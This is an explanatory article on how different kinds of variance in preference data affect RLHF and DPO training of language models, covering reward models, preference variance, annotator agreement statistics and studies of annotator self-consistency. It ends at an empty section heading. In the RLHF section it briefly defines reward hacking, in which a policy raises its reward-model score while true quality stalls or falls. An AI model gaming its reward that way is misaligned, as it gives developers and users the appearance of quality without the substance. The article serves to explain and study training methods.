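# How variance in preference data affects preference optimisation of language models

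## Preference data, training methods and the meanings of variance

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training in which people or AI judges compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more responses like the chosen ones. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after fine-tuning on example answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone.

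In preference data, some prompts draw responses of very different quality, while others draw near-copies. Annotators disagree with each other, and the same annotator may answer differently a week later. Researchers use "variance" for all of these and for two other things, so their findings can look contradictory. Some report that training works better on prompts with high variance, while others report that disagreement in the labels harms training. Both can be right because they are measuring different quantities.

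### How developers collect preference pairs

The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response the annotator preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so 4 responses give 6 pairs and 9 give 36. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model they trained on it overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step.

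*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes other common designs, including five-point scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better" and eight-point scales that don't allow a tie. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale but kept only the preferred response for training, which discarded the strength of the preference. Developers can also collect a rating for each response and build pairs from the ratings, or do without annotators where answers can be checked, as when one solution to a maths problem is correct and the other is not. Many now use a language model as the judge. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI-generated preference data is low-noise and high-bias.

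The label is only relative, so the preferred response may still be wrong. Developers also prefer to collect labels on responses from the model they are training, or a closely related one, which makes the labels noisier because two responses from one model tend to be similar. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with the method, reported significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task the same way and were trying to be consistent. It identified pairs of similar outputs as the hard cases.

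### From comparisons to rewards

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the labels to a numerical score:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$. The reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good $y$ is as a response to $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The preference probability depends only on the reward gap, which is the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it.

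Suppose a model has three equally likely responses to the prompt "Explain to a seven-year-old why the sky is blue". Response A is clear and correct. Responses B and C are correct but too technical, to about the same degree. Their rewards are 2, 0 and 0, respectively. The reward gap between A and B is 2, and σ(2) is 0.881, so about 88 annotators in 100 should prefer A. The gap between B and C is 0, so the vote should split evenly.

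*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent reading of the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response's score is its reward plus a random error, and the annotator picks the response with the higher score. The error has the same distribution for every response, so the model can represent a close vote only as a small reward gap. It therefore cannot distinguish people who see no difference between two responses from people who have strong but opposite preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating the Bradley-Terry model as a "local approximation to a complex feedback process", which seems right.

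Nobody observes the true rewards, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(g_\phi)\big],\qquad g_\phi=r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $r_\phi$ for its score, $g_\phi$ for the reward gap between winner and loser, $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset of pairs, $y_w$ for the response that won the comparison, $y_l$ for the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset. This is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences.

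If several people labelled each pair, the developer can keep the share of votes as a soft label. If $c$ is the share for the first response and $z$ is the first response's reward minus the second's, the loss on the pair is $-[c\log\sigma(z)+(1-c)\log(1-\sigma(z))]$, which is smallest where $\sigma(z)=c$. For a vote of six to four, that is a reward gap of about 0.41. If the developer records only the majority winner, $c$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. Only the other pairs in the dataset and the end of training then limit the gap.

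### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes the finished reward model and trains the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, to score highly on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

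The policy is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. In this formula, $\mathcal{D}$ supplies only prompts, and the policy generates the responses. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they diverge. The positive constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy would move towards responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where high scores may be poor evidence of quality. Raising the score while true quality stalls or falls is called reward hacking.

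This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy $\pi^{*}$ multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to add up to one. For the sky prompt, with $\beta$ equal to 1, the factors are $e^2$, 1 and 1. Response A rises from 33% to 79%, and B and C fall to about 11% each. Real models have far too many possible responses to compute $Z(x)$, so RLHF approaches the solution step by step by sampling responses, scoring them and shifting probability towards those with higher scores.

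Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the separate reward model by running the formula backwards. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward and obtained $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. What remains is the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. In the sky example the implicit rewards at the solution are 0.86 for A and −1.14 for B and C, and the gap is 2, as it should be. Putting implicit rewards into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

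$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_w-\beta\log\rho_l\big)\big],\qquad \rho_w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)},\quad \rho_l=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The ratios $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ compare the policy's probability of the winner and of the loser with the reference policy's, so $\beta\log\rho_w$ and $\beta\log\rho_l$ are the two implicit rewards. The average is again over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Training needs only these stored pairs, with no sampling from the policy. Each pair pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. At the start the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. Later, if the policy ranks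 a pair as its label does, with an implicit reward gap of 2, the pair has a weight of 0.12. If the label were reversed, the weight would be 0.88. Pairs with wrong labels therefore gain weight as the policy learns the correct rankings.

### Five things called variance

The sky example contains all five of the quantities that share the name.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. For rewards of 2, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.67 and the variance is 0.89. Reward variance equals half the average squared reward gap between two independent draws from the policy, so it measures how far apart the responses' rewards are. Doubling every reward quadruples the variance, so a comparison between reward models makes sense only after normalising their scores.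 Preference variance (PVar) measures the same spread in units of probability.

Annotator disagreement is variation among people labelling the same pair. If 88 annotators in 100 choose A over B, the variance of one label is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.105, where $p$ is the chance that the first response wins. If annotators split evenly between B and C, the variance is 0.25, the highest possible value. Published agreement rates can be converted to label variance because two annotators drawn at random disagree on a pair with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the label variance. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which implies an average label variance of about 0.137.

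Self-inconsistency concerns one pair and one judge. An annotator may choose B over C on Monday and C over B on Friday, and an AI judge may change its answer when the two responses swap places on the page. Lambert points out that people's preferences can also shift in the course of labelling many examples in a row. An even vote between B and C might mean that everybody is tossing a coin, or that half the annotators always choose B and the other half always choose C. If $p_a$ is the chance that annotator $a$ chooses B, label variance splits exactly into two parts:

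$$p(1-p)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_a\big[p_a(1-p_a)\big]}_{\text{self-inconsistency}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_a\big[p_a\big]}_{\text{differences between people}}$$

If annotators choose between two responses by tossing a fair coin, the label variance of 0.25 comes entirely from their inconsistency with themselves. If they are split evenly into two camps that always choose opposite responses, the variance is still 0.25, but it comes entirely from differences between people. A dataset with one label per pair cannot separate these cases, because that requires asking the same annotator the same question twice.

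A reward model may also be uncertain because it was trained on too little data. Suppose a developer trains three reward models on the same labels from different random starting points, and their estimates of the gap between A and B are 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6, a standard deviation of 0.6. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods for measuring a reward model's uncertainty, the most common measure is the spread across an ensemble like this one. More labels should bring the three estimates closer together, but the vote between A and B would still be 88 to 12. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) computes both the spread across an ensemble (epistemic uncertainty) and the spread across annotators (aleatoric uncertainty). The spread of an ensemble's scores can be misleading because the training loss depends only on the gaps between scores.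 Two reward models can give the same gap for every pair of responses and still give scores that differ by 5 throughout. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* avoid this with an extra loss term that keeps scores near zero.

Finally, variance can mean sampling noise in the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the parameters. Suppose an RLHF step draws two responses to the sky prompt and compares each score with the average of the two. In five draws out of nine, both responses have the same reward and contribute nothing to the gradient. In the other four, the step moves the model towards A. This noise falls as the batch grows. For DPO, *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives it as the variance of a single pair's gradient divided by the number of pairs in the batch. In reinforcement learning, engineers also reduce it by subtracting a well-chosen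 baseline from each reward, and *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives the baseline that minimises the noise. Razin and colleagues warn against confusing this noise with reward variance. The distinction matters because gradient noise is unwanted, while too little reward variance slows training.

### Computing preference variance

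Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, introduced PVar as a way to pick useful prompts for DPO. For a prompt $x$,

$$\mathrm{PVar}[x]=\mathrm{Var}_{y_i,\,y_j\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,p(x;y_i,y_j)\,\big],\qquad p(x;y_i,y_j)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)$$

where $y_i$ and $y_j$ are two independent responses from the policy. "Are you an AI assistant?" is their example of a prompt with low PVar, since the responses hardly differ. "How to hack a computer?" has high PVar, because some responses comply and others refuse.

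The formal definition uses the policy's implicit reward, which changes throughout training. It is also zero for every response at the start, so PVar would be zero for every prompt just when a developer wants to choose among them. In practice Guo and colleagues sample a few responses from the initial policy, score them with a fixed external reward model, and average over all ordered pairs of different responses:

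$$\widehat{\mathrm{PVar}}[x]=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(p(x;y_i,y_j)-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses. The mean probability is one half because every pair appears in both orders and the two probabilities add up to one.

For the sky prompt there are six ordered pairs. A against B and A against C each have a probability of 0.881, and the same pairs in reverse have 0.119. All four lie 0.381 from one half, and the square of that is 0.145. B against C is 0.5 in either order and contributes nothing. The sum is 0.580, and dividing by six gives a PVar of 0.097. The maximum is 0.25, which a prompt approaches when every pair is a foregone conclusion. (Drawing with replacement, so that a response can meet itself, would give 0.064. The difference matters with three responses and disappears with a real model, which almost never writes the same long text twice.)

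Guo and colleagues justify PVar over reward variance by noting that the DPO loss depends on reward differences, and they suggest that responses with similarly high rewards could still have high reward variance. But similar rewards always have low variance, whatever their level, and reward variance also depends only on differences. The two measures differ because PVar saturates, so one extreme score can dominate reward variance but not PVar. If the reward of A rises from 2 to 20, reward variance grows a hundredfold, from 0.89 to 89, while PVar rises from 0.097 to 0.167, its limit as long as B and C are tied.

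### How PVar relates to label variance

A line of algebra links PVar to disagreement. For any probability $p$,

$$p(1-p)+\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2=\left(p-p^2\right)+\left(p^2-p+\tfrac14\right)=\tfrac14$$

The first term is the label variance of a pair. The second is that pair's contribution to PVar. They always share out the same quarter between them:

| Reward gap | $p$ | Label variance, $p(1-p)$ | Contribution to PVar, $(p-\frac12)^2$ |
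|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.232 |

Averaging over all the pairs for a prompt gives

$$\mathrm{PVar}=\tfrac14-\text{mean label variance}$$

For the sky prompt the label variances are 0.105, 0.105 and 0.25. Their mean is 0.153, and 0.25 minus 0.153 is 0.097 again.

If the probabilities match what annotators do, annotators give consistent labels on prompts with high PVar. The claims that high variance helps and that disagreement hurts are then compatible, and nearly the same. Keeping only the prompts with the highest PVar also discards those on which people would have disagreed most.

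The matching condition requires the reward model to be calibrated, so that among pairs where it gives one response a probability of 0.8, annotators choose that response 80% of the time. The vote on each pair can still differ from 80-20. If half the pairs were 70-30 and half were 90-10, the average label variance would be 0.15 instead of 0.16. Annotators are therefore, on average, at least as consistent as a calibrated reward model implies. High PVar from such a model is good evidence that annotators agree, but low PVar is weaker evidence that they disagree, because the reward model may fail to detect a difference that people see.

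All of this fails when a reward model is confident where people are split. If it mistakenly scored response C at −4, the PVar of the sky prompt would more than double, to 0.208, even though annotators would still be evenly split between B and C. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that reward models trained on aggregated labels are prone to this error because they cannot distinguish unanimous pairs from evenly split ones. This is true for majority labels but too strong for soft labels, with which a split vote shrinks the reward gap and so lowers PVar, as Fang and colleagues note.

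## Surveys of disagreement among human annotators

High PVar goes with consistent labels only if the reward model's probabilities match annotators' choices. To check this, researchers give several people the same preference pairs and compare their answers. The amount of disagreement is fairly well established, but its cause is less certain. Annotators may have stable but different preferences, or many of them may give answers that would change if they were asked again.

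### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same response. It flatters the annotators, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator answered at random but kept the same overall mix of answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

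Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, had six people compare pairs of transcripts in which an AI agent handles a customer-service task. The two annotators who agreed most chose the same transcript in 61 of 75 pairs, so $p_o$ is 0.813. The order of the transcripts was random, so each position should be chosen about half the time, and $p_e$ is about 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is then 0.313/0.5, or 0.63. The two who agreed least chose the same transcript in 42 of 75 pairs, which is 56% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.12.

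When $p_e$ is one half, kappa has a simple relation to label variance, which is half the disagreement rate:

$$\kappa = 2p_o-1 = 1-4\,\overline{p(1-p)} = 4\,\overline{\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2}$$

where the bar means an average over pairs. The last expression is four times the quantity that PVar averages, with annotators' vote shares in place of a reward model's probabilities. The six annotators of the transcripts had an average kappa of 0.35, which implies an average label variance of about 0.16.

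Kappa can be misleading when one answer dominates. *PairPref* (2026) had two people check 200 test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Observed agreement was 0.995, but expected agreement was also 1 × 0.995 + 0 × 0.005 = 0.995, so kappa was 0. Preference labels are mostly free of this problem when researchers randomise the order of the responses.

Many surveys also ask how strong a preference is, and plain kappa treats "slightly better" against "much better" as a complete disagreement. Quadratic weighting fixes this by charging each disagreement the square of its distance on the scale:

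$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of pairs that the first annotator labels $i$ and the second labels $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two annotators use a scale from −2 (first response much better) to 2 (second much better). On four pairs, one gives 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the other gives 1, 2, −2 and −1. They never give the same number, so plain kappa is (0 − 0.25)/0.75 = −0.33. But they always prefer the same response, and their ratings always differ by one point. The average squared difference is 1, compared with 5 expected by chance, so the weighted kappa is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. Weighted and plain kappas are not comparable because they can differ this much on the same labels.

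Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators and to datasets in which not everyone labels every item. It equals $1-D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average distance between two labels on the same item and $D_e$ is the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole dataset. Preference labels rarely come close to the agreement reported in *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), which collected sentiment labels on comments about Bangladesh's July Uprising and found a kappa of 0.73 and an alpha of 0.71.

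Correlation is a poor measure of agreement between annotators. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators' ratings correlated at about 0.17, which the researchers at first took for low but positive agreement. But correlation ignores differences in how generously people rate, and these annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Alpha, which penalises such differences, was 0.014. This penalty can be too harsh for training on pairs, because if each annotator rates both responses and the developer takes the difference, a habit of rating everything high cancels out.

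### How many labels a pair needs

To know whether people are split on a particular pair, one must estimate $p$, the chance that an annotator prefers the first response. The number of labels required for a margin of error $m$ is approximately

$$n=\frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The label variance appears in the numerator, so the most contested pairs need the most labels. At $p=0.5$ with a margin of 10 percentage points, $n$ is 3.84 × 0.25/0.01 = 96.04, which rounds up to 97. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, give the counts for a range of cases:

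| Chance of preferring the first response | 95% confidence | 85% confidence | 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97 | 52 | 34 |
| 0.6 | 93 | 50 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 81 | 44 | 28 |
| 0.8 | 62 | 34 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 19 | 12 |

Lin and colleagues call this workload unacceptable and propose filtering the data with a reward model instead. Preference datasets typically have between one and five labels per pair. With four labels and an evenly split population, the margin of error is about 49 percentage points, so the vote on a single pair is very weak evidence of how the population is split. Four annotators will be unanimous on one in eight evenly split pairs. If 88% of people would prefer response A, as in the sky example, four annotators will still fail to be unanimous on 40% of such pairs. The share of pairs with some disagreement also grows with the number of annotators, even if nobody's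 preferences change.

Average label variance over a dataset is much easier to estimate than the variance of a single pair. Two labels per pair are enough, and with 10,000 pairs the disagreement rate has a standard error of under half a percentage point. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compute a variance for each item by putting its vote share into $p(1-p)$. This is reasonable but underestimates the variance when there are few labels. With four labels, the estimate is on average three quarters of the true value. Multiplying by $n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of labels, removes the bias but not the noise.

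### Disagreement in preference datasets

The early RLHF papers reported raw agreement, and their figures are now mainly of historical interest. The figure for InstructGPT was 72.6%. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) cites 63% from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022. The 2025 study also collected new labels for existing preference pairs, and these matched the original labels 59% of the time. Alpha among its own annotators was 0.25.

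In the most detailed survey, *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual annotators' labels for two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each labelled by four annotators, who could prefer either response slightly or significantly, or call a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each labelled by three to five annotators, who scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences by subtracting one response's score from the other's, counting a difference of 1 as slight and anything larger as significant.

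"Diverging Preferences" counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs on which everyone gave a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. Quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response was significantly preferred by at least one annotator. These smaller figures are more informative, because someone will sometimes dissent when most people only slightly prefer one response, but significant preferences in both directions are harder to attribute to a near tie.

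Users of the public files would have missed much of this. The original HelpSteer2 release, with 10,000 pairs, left out those with high disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues then read diverging pairs to work out the causes. They developed ten categories on 100 random examples from each dataset, and three of the researchers labelled another 50 from each to test the categories:

| Cause of disagreement | What differs between the responses | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
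|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Each answers a different valid reading of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Amount of detail or explanation | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Use of lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style of a poem, story or similar | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Level of expertise assumed in the reader | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to hold back on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
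| Capabilities | Whether the model says it cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | One answers and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Manner of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. In one MultiPref prompt, the user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two responses were 356 and 53 words long, and annotators disagreed about which was better. In the "errors" category, annotators may have missed a mistake or disagreed about how serious it was. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve matters such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt, and that most reflect individual taste rather than annotator error.

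The categories are plausible, and the researchers applied them with fair consistency (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 for choosing exactly the same set of causes). But they inferred the causes from the texts, so a careless choice between two responses of very different length would still look like a case of verbosity. No annotator judged the same pair twice, so the data can't distinguish stable taste from self-inconsistency. Ni and colleagues cite several studies of other labelling tasks that also attribute disagreement more to ambiguity and context than to carelessness. One of those studies is an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' own, so this support is not fully independent.

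Stable disagreement may also come from the instructions. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tired user who asks for health advice. An annotator who puts accuracy first, one who wants a referral to a doctor and one who wants to calm the user will choose different responses. Annotators are usually asked which response is better, but that question doesn't settle which of these principles takes priority. Buyl and colleagues found that annotators of two safety datasets had a great deal of discretion over such priorities and often used it arbitrarily.

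### Whether annotators agree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotation responses are not preferences. They draw on sixty years of survey research, including a classic finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. They distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but responds because the task requires an answer. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever seems important. A measurement artifact comes from the annotation process, for example when an annotator misreads the task. A genuine preference should stay the same on another day or with different wording, although it can be weak.

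Ghafouri and colleagues used two existing datasets to test how consistently individual people rate. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, and some saw the same response to the same prompt more than once. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, also out of 100. The researchers paired near-identical items rated by the same person and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. They found that 19.9% of 683 candidate pairs were inconsistent in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms. The PRISM figure is uncertain, because a robustness check at the same similarity threshold found that 54.9% of about 44,000 pairs were inconsistent.

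The inconsistent cases in PRISM were narrowed to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were identical. Of these, 25 were judged to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced one time and evasive the next.

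These cases show that some people give very different scores to the same text. They don't show how common non-attitudes are in preference data, because the researchers selected all 44 for being inconsistent. Eighteen involved greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, where preferences hardly matter. The classification also relied partly on the type of content, so the finding that greetings produce non-attitudes is nearly true by definition. And a person's score out of 100 can change a lot without changing which of two responses they would choose.

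The test on PluriHarms compared harm ratings for three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. Of the 281 responses, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points between wordings. For two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor, one annotator gave ratings of 100 and 0, and the average rating fell from 79.6 to 64.7. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader could dispute some of those decisions, but a 100-point difference on the reactor prompts is hard to defend.

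The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The filter divides the variance of all an annotator's ratings within one theme, such as animal cruelty, by the variance expected for a random selection of the same annotator's ratings. It does not use repeated questions. Someone who gives every animal-cruelty prompt a 95 therefore counts as perfectly consistent. Someone who gives 40 to the mild prompts and 100 to the graphic ones may count as inconsistent, even if they would repeat every rating exactly.

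The filter also favours strict annotators. Those in the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those in the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness, but the filter could equally be treating fine distinctions as noise. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The reversals show that the choice of annotators can change a majority label, which matters for five-member panels like those in the paper's simulation, but they are weak evidence that the discarded judgements weren't genuine.

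*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) ran a small, direct test of whether people's preferences stay the same when they repeat a comparison. Ten people compared responses from assistants that use remembered information about the user, then repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If a person's two answers to the same comparison are independent, the part of label variance due to self-inconsistency is half the rate of changed answers, or 0.32/2 = 0.16. That would account for practically all the label variance among the annotators in *PADMÉ*, and it exceeds the label variance of 0.137 implied by InstructGPT's agreement rate.

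The numbers come from different tasks, so they can't be subtracted from each other, and with 75 comparisons the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that people who disagree with each other are consistent in their own judgements.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When annotators saw the same pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, every rating was within one point of the original. Yet agreement between annotators (alpha) was only 0.329 for similarity of meaning and 0.606 for similarity of form. Annotators can therefore be consistent over time and still disagree with each other, at least about similarity, which is a more descriptive judgement than preference.

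Rewording the instructions has a smaller effect. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten annotators rated 650 items under reworded instructions. The researchers report a kappa of 0.80 for human agreement and a loss of 0.07 from the rewording, and cite an earlier study in which agreement fell from 0.81 to 0.72. These drops are too small to explain kappas of 0.3 on preference pairs. Consistency tests would also miss annotators who each interpret the instructions consistently but differently from one another. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will pass every retest but disagree with someone who takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

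The evidence does not establish that disagreement mostly reflects real differences in taste. Such differences may well explain the disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' pairs with significant preferences on both sides. But when two responses are close, many annotators' choices are probably random, as the one retest of preferences suggests.

Measuring both disagreement between annotators and each annotator's own inconsistency on the same pairs would not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5 to 8% of each annotator's items be repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at $0.50 a label, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. If several annotators also labelled each pair, a developer could separate the label variance between annotators from the variance within each annotator's labels.

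### Stated strength and confidence

What annotators say about their own judgements is an easier signal to collect. In the retest of memory preferences, people who had originally called one response slightly better chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%), which is not far from chance. The figure for the other comparisons was 34 of 46 (74%).

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether the stated strength of a preference also predicts agreement between people. They used HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2 with about 38,000 training comparisons, in which each annotator records which response they prefer and how strongly, from 1 to 3. They held out one annotator at a time and checked whether that annotator agreed with the others, keeping only cases where at least two others remained and all of them preferred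 the same response. The held-out annotator agreed in 96.35% of 3,236 votes where the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, and in all 1,864 votes at middle strength and all 2,065 at high strength.

The direction of the result is plausible, but the rates are suspiciously high. The reported totals fit exactly if every eligible pair had three labels, with 2,349 unanimous pairs supplying three votes each and 118 pairs split two to one supplying one each, for a total of 7,165. About 95% of these pairs would then be unanimous, whereas raw agreement between two people is normally 60 to 70% in this field. The most likely explanation is that the released data had already been filtered for agreement, as HelpSteer2's had. If that filtering removed pairs whose labels were far apart, almost no pairs with a strong majority and a dissenter would remain, and the perfect scores would partly reflect the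 filtering. Khorasani and colleagues warn that their rates hold only where the remaining annotators agree and do not imply universal agreement in HelpSteer3.

Annotators of Chang and colleagues' transcripts agreed more often when they were certain of their choices. The six annotators, all from the researchers' own company, worked in two panels of three and rated their confidence in each choice as a guess, leaning or certain. Alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three members of a panel were certain and 0.270 on the other 109. Taken two at a time, annotators agreed in 137 of 176 comparisons (78%) when both were certain and in 167 of 274 (61%) otherwise.

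Annotators' confidence predicts their agreement, so developers who collect confidence ratings can find many of the unreliable labels without paying for repeat annotations. But two annotators who were both certain still chose opposite transcripts more than a fifth of the time. In those cases they were probably not guessing, so either they valued different things or one of them had missed something in a long transcript.

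### The step from labels to a trained model

Agreement rates alone cannot predict how disagreement affects a trained model, because two datasets with the same kappa could have quite different effects. Random errors in the minority labels tend to cancel out over many similar pairs, but if those labels come from annotators who consistently prefer long answers, the model can learn to write long answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency improves a reward model, and Zhang and colleagues had to train reward models to see how the models score contested pairs.

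To isolate the effect of the labels, an experimenter has to change them while keeping the prompts and responses the same. Comparing models trained on contested and uncontested pairs would not isolate it, because contested pairs more often have a vague prompt, a refusal or two responses of similar quality, and each of these could affect training by itself.

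## Repeated tests of AI judges

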